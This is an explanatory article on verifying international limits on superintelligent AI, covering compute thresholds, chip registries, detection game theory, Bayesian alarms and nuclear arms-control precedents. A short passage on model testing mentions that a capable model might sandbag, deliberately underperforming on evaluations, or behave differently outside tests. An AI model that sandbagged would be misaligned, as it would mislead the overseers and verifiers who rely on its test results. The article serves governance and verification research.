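# Verifying limits on superintelligent AI: how a party could confirm that others are not building a dangerous system

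## What would have to be confirmed, and why is a promise not enough?

Artificial superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Some researchers want states to agree not to build it, or to build it much more slowly. Since about 2023, a small field has worked on verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether the other parties to such an agreement are keeping it. Much of the method comes from nuclear arms control, where inspectors have relied on declared inventories, site visits and satellite pictures for decades.

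Even rivals who both fear the technology would need to check on each other. Each may prefer that both hold back rather than race, yet fear holding back alone more than racing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study written mostly at the American research institute RAND, points out that a state that takes precautions alone weakens its own AI industry and remains exposed to whatever the other state's systems do. It adds that lawmakers in both the United States and China appeared to back away from stricter domestic rules for fear of falling behind. A lone pause would also gain little time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, guessed that if the United States stopped by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

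A promise does little about this, because a state that meant to cheat would make the same promise. Baker and colleagues note that watching the rival's public products would miss any system the rival keeps to itself, such as one that runs cyberattacks or does in-house research. The remaining options are to shut everything down or to check. The technical tools for checking are not ready, so a pause on training today would probably mean closing data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a non-specialist's survey of the field by David (in Somerville) (2026). With better tools, the data centres could turn back on, and states would give up less and take less risk by joining an agreement.

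In computer security terms, the prover is the party whose compliance is in question, and the verifier is the party or joint body that checks it. In a treaty between two states, each would be both prover and verifier. A company can also be a prover, with its own government or an international inspectorate as the verifier.

### Why the rules count chips and operations

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with extinction risk from AI, and their paper contains a full draft treaty. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector can measure that capability, though it may be the right thing to worry about, and a convincing demonstration would come too late. So agreements have to limit what people can observe: how many chips a party owns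 and where they are, how large its training runs are, what its researchers work on, and what its models can do in tests.

Most proposals focus on chips and training runs. Training creates or changes a model by adjusting its internal numbers. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Both use compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes a trillion trillion operations.

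Chips differ in how fast they do that work. Their capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, where one equivalent is the capacity of a single H100, a data-centre chip from NVIDIA. Scher and colleagues put that capacity at 990 trillion operations per second. Ten thousand H100s at full speed would complete 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours. Real training runs reach perhaps half of full speed or less, so two or three days is more realistic.

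Compute is a proxy for danger, and Scher and colleagues admit that they would rather limit what a model can do. But nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas a developer can estimate compute in advance. Compute has also tracked ability fairly well, since recent advances have come mainly from larger training runs. And it leaves physical traces, because frontier AI needs thousands of expensive chips with few other purposes. Baker and colleagues considered accounting for electricity or algorithms instead, but found both less promising because electricity has too many other uses and an algorithm fits on a storage device that anyone can hide.

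The proxy can err in both directions. A large run may produce a harmless model, and a small one may produce a dangerous model, especially since the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. Baker and colleagues point out that even perfect proof that a model took fewer than X operations to train, or scored below Y on a test, would not show that X and Y were the right limits. The MIRI draft addresses this with a legal presumption that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. Arms control has used crude numbers in a similar way. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. With a limit like that, the parties at least don't have to argue about what counts as a dangerous bomb.

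### Four things to confirm

Baker and colleagues break verification into four subgoals, adapting a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The prover first declares its large collections of chips and what it does with them. Anything missing from this declaration counts as undeclared.

A hypothetical example shows how the four differ. A state declares one data centre with 20,000 H100 chips. It reports that it used 5,000 of them in June to train a model for reading medical scans, and the other 15,000 to answer customers' questions with an older model.

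The report may be false. The 5,000 chips may have trained a general-purpose model, and the scan-reading model may be a decoy from last year. The verifier therefore has to confirm that the declared uses are accurate. One method is recomputation, in which the verifier reruns a sample of the declared work to see whether it gives the recorded result. Another is attestation, a signed statement by a chip about its identity, location, software or activity. Devices that tap the data passing between chips could also expose a mismatch between declared and actual use.

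An accurate report may still describe a violation. A state might train exactly the model it declared, but on data that included forbidden biological sequences, and hope that nobody would look. So after establishing what happened, the verifier still has the difficult task of judging whether the declared uses have the required properties, which means testing the model and examining its data and code.

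A declared site could also do undeclared work on the side. Suppose the report is true of 19,000 chips, but the remaining thousand spent part of June on something else. That is one chip in twenty, and a thousand H100s at full speed reach 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days. To rule this out, the verifier has to confirm that the declared work accounts for all the computing the chips could have done. Power meters and other sensors, network taps, and the chips' own logs can provide evidence for this.

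Finally, the data centre may comply fully while the prover trains the forbidden system in a second one, under a mountain or inside an ordinary warehouse. This is a typical covert project, meaning AI development that breaks an agreement and that the prover deliberately hides. Confirming that no undeclared sites exist takes different methods, such as tracking chips from the factory, satellite images and intelligence work.

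Whistleblowers and interviews with staff can help with all four, since insiders may know of any kind of violation. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent "layers" of verification. Three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. The other three are technical, and consist of features built into chips, network taps, and physical sensors such as power meters. They think each layer could in principle cover every subgoal by itself, but they expect a determined prover to get around the technical layers until much more research and testing is done.

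If all four claims hold, no large-scale use of compute can have broken the rules. But a prover who wants to cheat needs only one gap and will look for the widest, so excellent monitoring of declared sites does little good if hidden ones are easy to run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that they focused mostly on controlling chips already under supervision, and less on finding hidden chips or keeping new ones from escaping supervision. A prover might also split a violation into small parts, such as some side work and a small hidden site, so Baker and colleagues suggest stricter thresholds for each subgoal to leave a margin for this.

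Baker and colleagues' framework covers only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. Three thousand H100s running for three months at 40 per cent of full speed perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Methods that are good enough for the framework's purpose may therefore be too coarse for an agreement with much lower limits.

### What the proposed agreements would forbid

Some proposals set much lower limits. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory found numerical thresholds in four of the eight proposals they reviewed, all from 2025. The four are the MIRI draft, *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table converts limits on processing speed into approximate H100-equivalents and adds a 2026 plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

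| Proposal | Forbidden training | Training under licence or monitoring | Rules on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | Above 10^24 FLOP; above 10^23 for further training of an existing model | Above 10^22 FLOP | Registration and monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Above 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | Above 10^27 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP | Licence above about 100 H100-equivalents; ban above about 10,000 |
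| Aguirre | Above 10^27 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP | Licence above about 1,000 H100-equivalents; ban above about 100,000 |
| AI Futures Project | All new training during a first pause; later, whatever the parties agree to ban | Later training, with the research open to all | Registration of chip factories, buyers and data centres |

The strict limits differ by a factor of a thousand. To reach 10^27 FLOP in four months, a violator would need around 100,000 H100s running at full speed, which would be hard to hide, whereas reaching 10^24 FLOP in the same time would take only about a hundred. A lower limit leaves more room for error about what is dangerous, but it requires the verifier to detect much smaller violations.

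The MIRI draft, dated November 2025, is the strictest and most detailed of the four. It lets anyone train a new model below 10^22 FLOP without asking and bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, though the treaty's technical body can grant exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars. Runs between those thresholds are monitored. The developer must report the run in advance, hand over the code, give supervised access to the data and estimate the total FLOP. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. The run may use only techniques from an approved list, and the technical body can order a pause if the model starts to show worrying abilities. The monitoring is partly meant to show the authorities how much ability a given amount of compute now produces, so that they can move the thresholds.

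Companies had already trained models with more compute than the upper limit allows. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. Anyone can download many of these models, and no treaty can recall them. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using them but forbid post-training (further training of a finished model) above 10^23 FLOP.

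To support all this, the registration rule would require any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity, roughly $500,000 worth in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility, whether the chips share a building or work together over a fast network. States would have 120 days to find and gather such clusters. They would also update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. The threshold is meant to be high enough to leave private individuals alone and low enough to make it awkward to split a large project into small pieces.

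An unregistered cluster of sixteen H100s would need about two years at full speed to reach 10^24 FLOP, so it is a poor way to break the main ban. But it would reach the 10^23 limit on post-training in about ten weeks and 10^22 in one, so the registration rule does much less to protect the post-training limit or the monitored band. A cheat with several small clusters would be faster still. Scher and colleagues call their figures best guesses that need further study. Their draft also restricts research that would make AI more capable or verification harder, so it does not rely on controlling chips alone.

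*AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A* and published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, presents its recommendation as a scenario in which the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. The plan begins with inference-only verification, which Lui (2026) defines in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* as establishing that monitored chips do nothing except run permitted models. Training resumes later under "total research transparency". Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that this means everyone can see anything that one AI researcher can see, and the parties then discuss what to ban. Companies would publish their algorithms but could no longer train new models for public download. The sympathetic essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* concedes that this limits freedom.

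Dean and Larsen, who helped write the plan, have since proposed a different type of limit. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) proposes restricting the share of a company's compute used to make AI more capable. In its illustration, the share drops from 66 to 20 per cent. A verifier would have to classify work by its purpose as well as measure it, and Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method of disclosure would not withstand serious attempts to cheat without further safeguards.

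### Trust in the other party and trust in the AI

Under these agreements, a verifier mostly has to check whether people have been honest, such as whether a state declared all its chips or a company trained the model it described. Because people can lie, the verifier needs evidence that does not depend on their word.

Testing a model raises a separate problem, because a prover with complete records can still present a dangerous model in good faith. The model may behave differently outside the test, and Scher and colleagues stress that nobody can say with any certainty how a present-day model would act in situations unlike its training. A capable model might also sandbag, meaning deliberately underperform on a test. People can sandbag too, by presenting a weakened version of their model. Either kind of sandbagging can make a low score misleading, but better surveillance of the prover helps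 only when people are responsible.

The two kinds of trust can also overlap. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents might run some of the tests, because a human inspector could take a rival's secrets home. The verifier would then depend on one AI system to report on another.

A cap on the size of training runs avoids part of this problem because it aims to prevent a possibly dangerous system from being built, so nobody has to judge whether that system is dangerous. This works only if the cap comes early enough. Scher and colleagues argue that once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, the rules must cover inference as well as training, and the checks become more invasive.

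## How sure would a party need to be?

No set of checks will find every violation, so a state that joins an agreement has to decide how much doubt it can accept. That depends heavily on what each side could gain by cheating, as a simple game helps show. Two states each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one of them, and higher numbers are better.

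| | The other state restrains | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 or 4 | 1 |

### Reassurance and deterrence

Suppose that a state gets 3 if both sides restrain, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it restrains alone. If p is the probability that the other state restrains, restraint brings 3p on average and racing brings 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is the better choice once p exceeds 50 per cent. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each side prefers to keep the agreement if the other does, and would race only out of fear that the other will. Good evidence can solve the problem by itself if it raises both sides' estimates of p above 50 per cent.

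If racing alone is worth 4, a state does better by racing, however sure it is that the other will hold back. Restraint is still worth 3p, but racing is now worth 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, which is always 1 more. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race and get 1, though both would get 3 if they held back. Restraint becomes the better choice only if cheating is risky enough. Suppose the verifier catches a cheat in time with probability d, and a state that is caught gets 0. If the other state holds back, cheating is then worth 4 × (1 − d), which is less than 3 once d exceeds 25 per cent.

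The required chance of detection rises above one in four as the gain from racing alone grows. If racing alone is worth T, the chance of detection has to exceed 1 − 3/T, which is 70 per cent when T is 10 and 97 per cent when T is 100. So a government that expects superintelligence to give its owner lasting control of the world would be very hard to deter by inspection.

People disagree about which game describes the choice states face. *Some Simple Economics of AGI (2026)* treats a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone always loses and everyone cuts safety to the minimum. But that formula leaves out any catastrophe that strikes both sides, which almost guarantees that racing wins. A government that expected a hastily built superintelligence to kill its own citizens too would score racing alone at 2 or lower. Even so, the danger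 may not be enough to stop states from cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* points out that the benefits of more capable AI go mainly to its developer, while the catastrophic risks fall on everyone.

Verification can also make cheating less attractive, even without the threat of punishment, by stopping a defector from building a large lead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (2025)* argues that the most stable agreement is the one that gives the first defector the smallest increase in its chance of winning the race.

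*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower as a more detailed game. The penalty for a caught cheat is that the other country starts racing again. (In the small game, this penalty would give a caught cheat 1 instead of 0 and raise the detection threshold from 25 to 33 per cent.) With Gan's illustrative payoffs, a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a country that cheats anyway goes undetected 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring in Gan's model. A party that worries about a reckless or badly informed rival therefore needs a much higher chance of detection than one that only wants to make cheating unprofitable.

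The small game leaves out a good deal, such as a company cheating without its government's knowledge, or a third country racing while the other two watch each other. It also assumes that each side knows how much the other values the prize. If inspectors aim for a 30 per cent chance of detection because they think a rival values the prize at 4, they will fail to deter a rival who actually values it at 10.

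The penalty is not certain either. Gan ran the game with risks based on estimates from the AI Futures Project, under which a full race ends in catastrophe about 80 per cent of the time. At those odds, the leading country would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating by racing. The follower can work this out, so no amount of monitoring deters it until about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. Finally, neither game accounts for false alarms.

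### What an alarm is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a violation after a check, based on the probability before the check, the rate at which the check detects real violations, and its false-alarm rate.

Suppose a government sees a 20 per cent chance that its rival runs a covert project. Its check detects 80 per cent of such projects and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of honest rivals. In 1,000 cases like this, 200 rivals would have a project, and 160 of them would set off the alarm. Of the 800 honest rivals, 40 would set it off too. So 160 of the 200 alarms are real:

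P(project | alarm) = (0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 80 per cent

The check raises no alarm in the other 800 cases, 40 of which contain a project, so the probability of a project falls to 5 per cent when there is no alarm. In the assurance game, these results would be enough for the government to decide what to do. If there is no alarm, it can be 95 per cent confident that its rival is holding back, and it should hold back as well. After an alarm it can be only 20 per cent confident, well short of the 50 per cent it needs to justify restraint.

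Now suppose the government starts with a 2 per cent estimate that its rival has a project. Out of 1,000 such rivals, 20 have a project and 16 of them set off the alarm, but so do 49 of the 980 honest ones. Only 16 of the 65 alarms, about 25 per cent, are real. The government should still keep to the agreement, since it is about 75 per cent confident in the rival, but it should certainly look again. A second alarm from an unrelated check with the same error rates would raise the probability of a project to about 84 per cent. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure (2025)* calls the general problem a Bayesian trap: when targets are rare enough, most alerts are false even if each false alert is very unlikely. This matters especially for a verifier watching a very large number of chips.

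Nobody has statistics that give the starting probability, so two governments could receive the same alarm, reason correctly, and reach probabilities of 80 and 25 per cent. That is a good reason to decide beforehand what will follow an alarm. In the agreement that *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses as a test case, the parties settle in advance what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences are.

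However, an alarm should lead to another check before any penalty. With a monthly check that has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, an honest party would have a 46 per cent chance of being falsely accused at least once a year. If each accusation automatically reduced its payoff to 0, the expected payoff from honesty would fall from 3 to about 1.6. To deter cheating in the game with a prize of 4, the yearly chance of catching a cheat would then have to exceed about 59 per cent, up from 25 per cent.

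### Checks that fail together

Most proposals rely on several imperfect checks. If three checks each detect a covert project half the time, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent, so at least one detects it 87.5 per cent of the time. If they always fail in the same cases, the second and third add nothing, and the detection rate stays at 50 per cent.

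Reality probably lies in between. Suppose that in one case out of five the prover has a trick that defeats all three checks, and that in the other four the checks fail independently. If each check still detects half of all projects overall, the three together detect about 76 per cent. Adding more checks that the same trick defeats can never raise the total above 80 per cent.

More checks also mean more false alarms. If each check has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, an honest party will set off at least one of three independent checks about 14 per cent of the time. The verifier could require at least two alarms before acting, which would reduce false alarms to less than 1 per cent but lower the chance of detection back to 50 per cent.

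Nuclear inspectors have long worked with overlapping evidence. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes how the IAEA compares a state's own reports with inspection results and other information, such as news, trade data and tips from other states. The comparison helps most when the sources miss different things. If a state leaves a secret plant out of its reports, inspectors who visit only reported sites will miss it too, so two of the three sources fail for the same reason.

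A shared instrument can cause the same trouble. *Constrained Bayesian Networks (2017)* models an inspection based on a design from AWE, the British nuclear weapons establishment. The inspectors may not see the object they are testing, so they rely on information barriers, devices that indicate whether the object is a weapon without revealing its design. The host might tamper with these devices, so the inspectors pick some at random to examine and use others for the measurement. An AI verifier would face a similar risk if the data from its chip attestations, network taps and power meters all passed through one computer that the prover could alter.

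### In time to act

Detection helps only if it leaves time to respond. A check is timely when

detection delay + response time < time the violator needs to finish

If a covert project takes ten months to complete, and the other states discover it after six and need five more to respond, they are a month too late. So the detection probability in the game should include only discoveries that leave enough time to respond.

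The IAEA's inspection goals specify both a quantity and a time. The 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors at a declared site try to establish that nobody has diverted that much. How quickly they need to detect a diversion depends on how long it would take to turn the material into bomb parts, assuming the necessary plants already exist. The estimate is seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

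The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that detection time should roughly match this conversion time. But inspectors may accept a longer delay in a state where the IAEA has found no sign of undeclared material. In Bayesian terms, such a state has a lower prior probability of cheating. The IAEA also expects the risk of early detection to deter states, but it calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable" and gives no threshold like the game's 25 per cent.

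For AI, a cap on the size of training runs could serve as the significant quantity, and the time needed to reach the cap could stand in for conversion time. A thousand H100s would reach the cap in MIRI's draft treaty in about twelve days, so a run could easily end before the next 90-day update to the chip register. Catching such a run requires nearly continuous monitoring. Daley notes that detecting a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning.

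The time available to detect cheating may also shrink while everyone complies. In Gan's model, both countries freeze their AI's abilities but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating on the first day needs 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader. One that starts after a year needs only 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. A verifier who takes ten months to notice cheating is therefore fast enough at the start but too slow a year later. Monitoring good enough to deter cheating also becomes more expensive, and after about 19 months the countries would rather race than pay for it. If a response takes two months to organise, they reach that point at about month 11.

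These dates depend on chosen payoffs and costs, and on the AI Futures Project's guess that the follower starts six months behind. The shrinking itself results from growth in computing power, so an agreement that also limited new chips should slow it. A follower with as much compute as the leader would be harder to handle because, at the start, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up.

### Three inspections or seven

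Between 1958 and 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests, and much of the argument was about how sure they needed to be. Seismographs could pick up underground explosions but could not always tell them from earthquakes. In 1960 the United States therefore proposed inspecting the sites of about 30 per cent of unexplained events, which it thought would be enough to deter cheating (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*). At the time this meant about twenty inspections a year on Soviet territory.

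The Soviet side feared spying and offered two or three inspections. By the end of 1962 the American side wanted eight to ten, as President Kennedy wrote in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963). Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, believed that the American negotiator had already come down to between two and four, which Kennedy denied. By April 1963 the Soviet side was offering three and the American side wanted seven. Kennedy and the British prime minister attributed the gap to "two different lines of reasoning" in a letter included in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). The West wanted enough inspections to make cheating risky, while Khrushchev thought inspection unnecessary and offered a few only to get an agreement. No seismologist could have derived either number, so Daley regards both as political judgments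 about how much doubt to tolerate.

By 1962, new data suggested that the Soviet Union had about 10 to 15 unexplained seismic events a year above the size of a fairly large test. Suppose one of twelve such events was a secret test, and that inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test. Three inspections would find it 25 per cent of the time, and seven would find it 58 per cent of the time. If three of the twelve events were secret tests, three inspections would find at least one 62 per cent of the time, and seven would do so 95 per cent of the time. So even with the three inspections the Soviets offered, anyone planning a series of tests, which developing a new weapon usually takes, would have run a substantial risk of being caught. But the proposed ban also covered smaller explosions, which would have been mixed in with more earthquakes.

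The negotiators reached no compromise, and the 1963 treaty left underground tests legal. Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 underground tests in the next three decades. They also found that the experts had been far too pessimistic. In 1959 an American seismologist told Congress to expect 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China that would look like a five-kiloton explosion. The true number was about zero. By the late 1960s, seismic monitoring was as good as the United States had wanted in 1963.

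The United States had reason to be cautious, because detecting a test quickly did not ensure a quick response. All three countries had stopped testing in late 1958. In the late summer of 1961, the Soviet Union suddenly resumed with its largest series ever, which it had plainly been preparing for some time. The United States detected the explosions quickly, but its laboratories had not even been allowed to buy cable, in case that looked like preparation to test. It carried out a small underground test within about two weeks but, partly by choice, did not resume atmospheric tests until the following April.

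### What inspectors caught and missed

Later treaties let inspectors in. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the strongest nuclear verification systems, including those of the START treaties on American and Russian long-range weapons, detected every known attempt at a serious violation. But Baker counts at most a few such attempts. If there were three, a system that detects only half of all violations would still have had a 12.5 per cent chance of catching them all. The record also omits any violations that nobody has discovered.

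The last of these treaties, New START, gave each side 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons, according to the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). Inspectors came at short notice, chose one missile and counted its warheads, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. If a state had overloaded a tenth of its missiles, ten random checks would find at least one of them 65 per cent of the time. If it had overloaded one in a hundred, the chance would be about 10 per cent. The parties could accept the risk of missing a violation because a handful of extra warheads would not have changed the balance between two large arsenals.

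The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START between 2011 and early 2020, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. The pandemic then halted the visits. Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, and it expired in February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The system ended for political reasons, although its methods had worked.

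Undeclared sites have been the main weakness of nuclear verification. The IAEA's older safeguards concentrated on declared plants, and Baker reports that they repeatedly missed secret ones. The worst case was Iraq, which came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. That discovery, after the 1991 Gulf War, led governments to give the IAEA wider powers in 1997.

Inspection powers can expose violations only if governments use them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory, but no member has ever done so. Perhaps the threat has been enough to deter violations, but accusing another member is also politically risky, especially if the inspectors find nothing. If an inspection would expose a violation 80 per cent of the time, but governments acted on only one well-founded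 suspicion in ten, the chance of detecting a suspected violation this way would be 8 per cent.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no standing inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected the truth, but the Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this credible because natural outbreaks do happen. The outbreak therefore could not prove that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty. Members could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. A defector provided firm evidence in 1989, and Russia's president admitted the programme in 1992.

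The opposite error preceded the invasion of Iraq. An American intelligence estimate of October 2002 stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. UN inspectors returned that November, carried out more than 700 inspections and found no active programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and their own search teams found no stockpiles either. The teams concluded that Iraq had destroyed nearly all of its old weapons in 1991.

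Many officials had thought from the start that Iraq was very likely guilty, and its earlier deception gave them some reason to. They also expected Iraq to hide its weapons well, so a fruitless search changed few minds. Suppose a government starts out 80 per cent sure that a weapons programme exists, and a check with a 5 per cent false alarm rate finds nothing. If the check would detect 80 per cent of real programmes, the probability should fall to 46 per cent. If the government believes the check would detect only 10 per cent, the probability should fall only to 79 per cent. The evidence was also less independent than it looked, because dozens of reports about mobile germ laboratories came from a single informant, who had made the story up.

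### How far the comparison reaches

Large AI projects resemble nuclear programmes in some useful ways. They need scarce equipment in large buildings, and both states and companies run them. A verifier can compare an inventory with what inspectors find, and a small random sample can expose large-scale cheating. Baker adds that every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one. He concludes that similar preparation could reduce the problems of checking AI chips to ones that arms controllers have managed before, such as conflicts between openness and military secrecy.

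AI limits may differ from nuclear arms control more in the stakes than in the equipment. A few hidden warheads made little difference to a superpower, but a single hidden training run might be decisive. Daley notes that arms control rested partly on each side accepting that the other could destroy it, and that a race for a lasting monopoly may give the parties no such reason for restraint. In the game, this corresponds to a very large prize, for which 25 per cent detection is far from enough.

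The quantities that inspectors look for are also less stable, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will still be a significant quantity in twenty years. A thief can copy a finished model without leaving a gap in the stock, as stolen plutonium would. There may also be little time to learn from mistakes. Daley notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the 1996 test-ban treaty. The pause in the AI Futures Project's plan would last only five years, from 2035 to 2040.

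## Can the world's AI chips be counted and located?

Nuclear inspectors start from a list of how much material a state has and where it is. An AI verifier would need a similar list, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends listing chips rather than data centres. Developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so the size of any single site matters less. A secret data centre may also be hard to find, but chips come from a supply chain so narrow that a verifier could watch nearly all of it.

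### A handful of factories

To make the most advanced chips, a factory prints circuit patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that do this. TSMC, in Taiwan, produces almost all advanced logic, the part of a chip that does the arithmetic. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside the logic and feed it data. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make these stacks. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins logic to memory.

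Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a verifier could follow every new chip from these plants to a monitored data centre. If tracking failed, states could halt production by closing the plants, since there are only a few.

### From the wafer to the server

No global registry of AI chips exists. If one did, it might follow a single H100 like this.

TSMC makes the chip on silicon wafers that each have room for about sixty. The registry would record how many wafers went in, how many working chips came out and what happened to the rejects. Inspectors would have to check these records at the plant, which could hide working chips by reporting them as defective. For example, if 1,000 wafers hold 60,000 chips and 25 per cent are defective, a plant that reports 30 per cent can keep 3,000 working chips off the registry. Inspectors would therefore want to count the rejects and see them destroyed.

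At the packaging plant, workers join the chip to five stacks of high-bandwidth memory. It leaves with a serial number and its own secret cryptographic key. The registry would hold the serial number and a matching public key, which lets anyone check the chip's signature without knowing the secret key. Memory sales provide another check, because those 3,000 missing chips would need 15,000 stacks. A cheater would have to falsify the memory makers' sales records as well.

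NVIDIA sells some chips directly to their users. Others go through a server builder such as Dell or Super Micro, or through a distributor and then a reseller. The registry would record the buyer and destination at each sale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how auditors could pick chips at random and compare their contracts, customs filings, shipping documents and warehouse receipts. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as a weak check by itself, because people can forge documents or hide a buyer behind several companies. Resellers are also numerous and spread around the world. Under American law, NVIDIA and the server builders are responsible for a reseller diverting chips only if they knew it intended to, although they may not deliberately avoid finding out.

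Finally, the data centre's operator installs the server and reports the building, the rack and the serial numbers, which an inspector can compare with the machines. The operator must then keep the entry current, including when chips break. In one fleet of 1,056 chips that Avellar and Grunewald cite, operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, the owners of 20 million chips would replace about 90,000 a year. A cheating operator could falsely report a few thousand more failures and keep the working chips, so the verifier would need to collect the broken chips or watch them being destroyed.

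American records fall far short of this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, has figures for what exporters have shipped over time, but not for what most sites hold now. It does require inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from some pre-approved foreign data centres. An agreement between the United States and China would probably need a joint body to keep the registry, since neither would trust a list the other could edit.

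### What a 10-millisecond reply proves

A registry entry shows where a chip ought to be. One way to check it without a visit is to time a message. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 3,000 km in 10 milliseconds, so if the reply takes that long, the chip must be within about 1,500 km of the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore, the chip can't be on Hainan island or the Chinese mainland, which are about 2,000 km away or more. Bangkok is only a little over 800 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 5.5 milliseconds to rule out China.

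Real replies are slower than the formula's ideal. Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and signing the reply takes time. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the distance the verifier cannot rule out. For this reason, Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing many landmarks near countries with a high risk of smuggling.

A fast reply proves that the chip is near. A slow reply proves very little, because the chip may be far away, the network may be busy, or someone may be adding delay on purpose. A prover can therefore make a chip's location uncertain but can't make the chip look closer than it is, since no signal travels faster than light. The verifier loses this guarantee if it narrows the circle of possible locations by assuming ordinary internet speeds, because a prover with a faster private cable can then make a chip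 appear to be somewhere else.

The result also depends on the secret key staying inside that one chip. If smugglers copied the key, an ordinary computer near the Singapore landmark could sign the replies on time while the chip worked in Shenzhen. Forwarding the messages to Shenzhen would not work, because the round trip would add at least 17 milliseconds. The landmarks need protection too, since anyone who controls one can falsify its timings.

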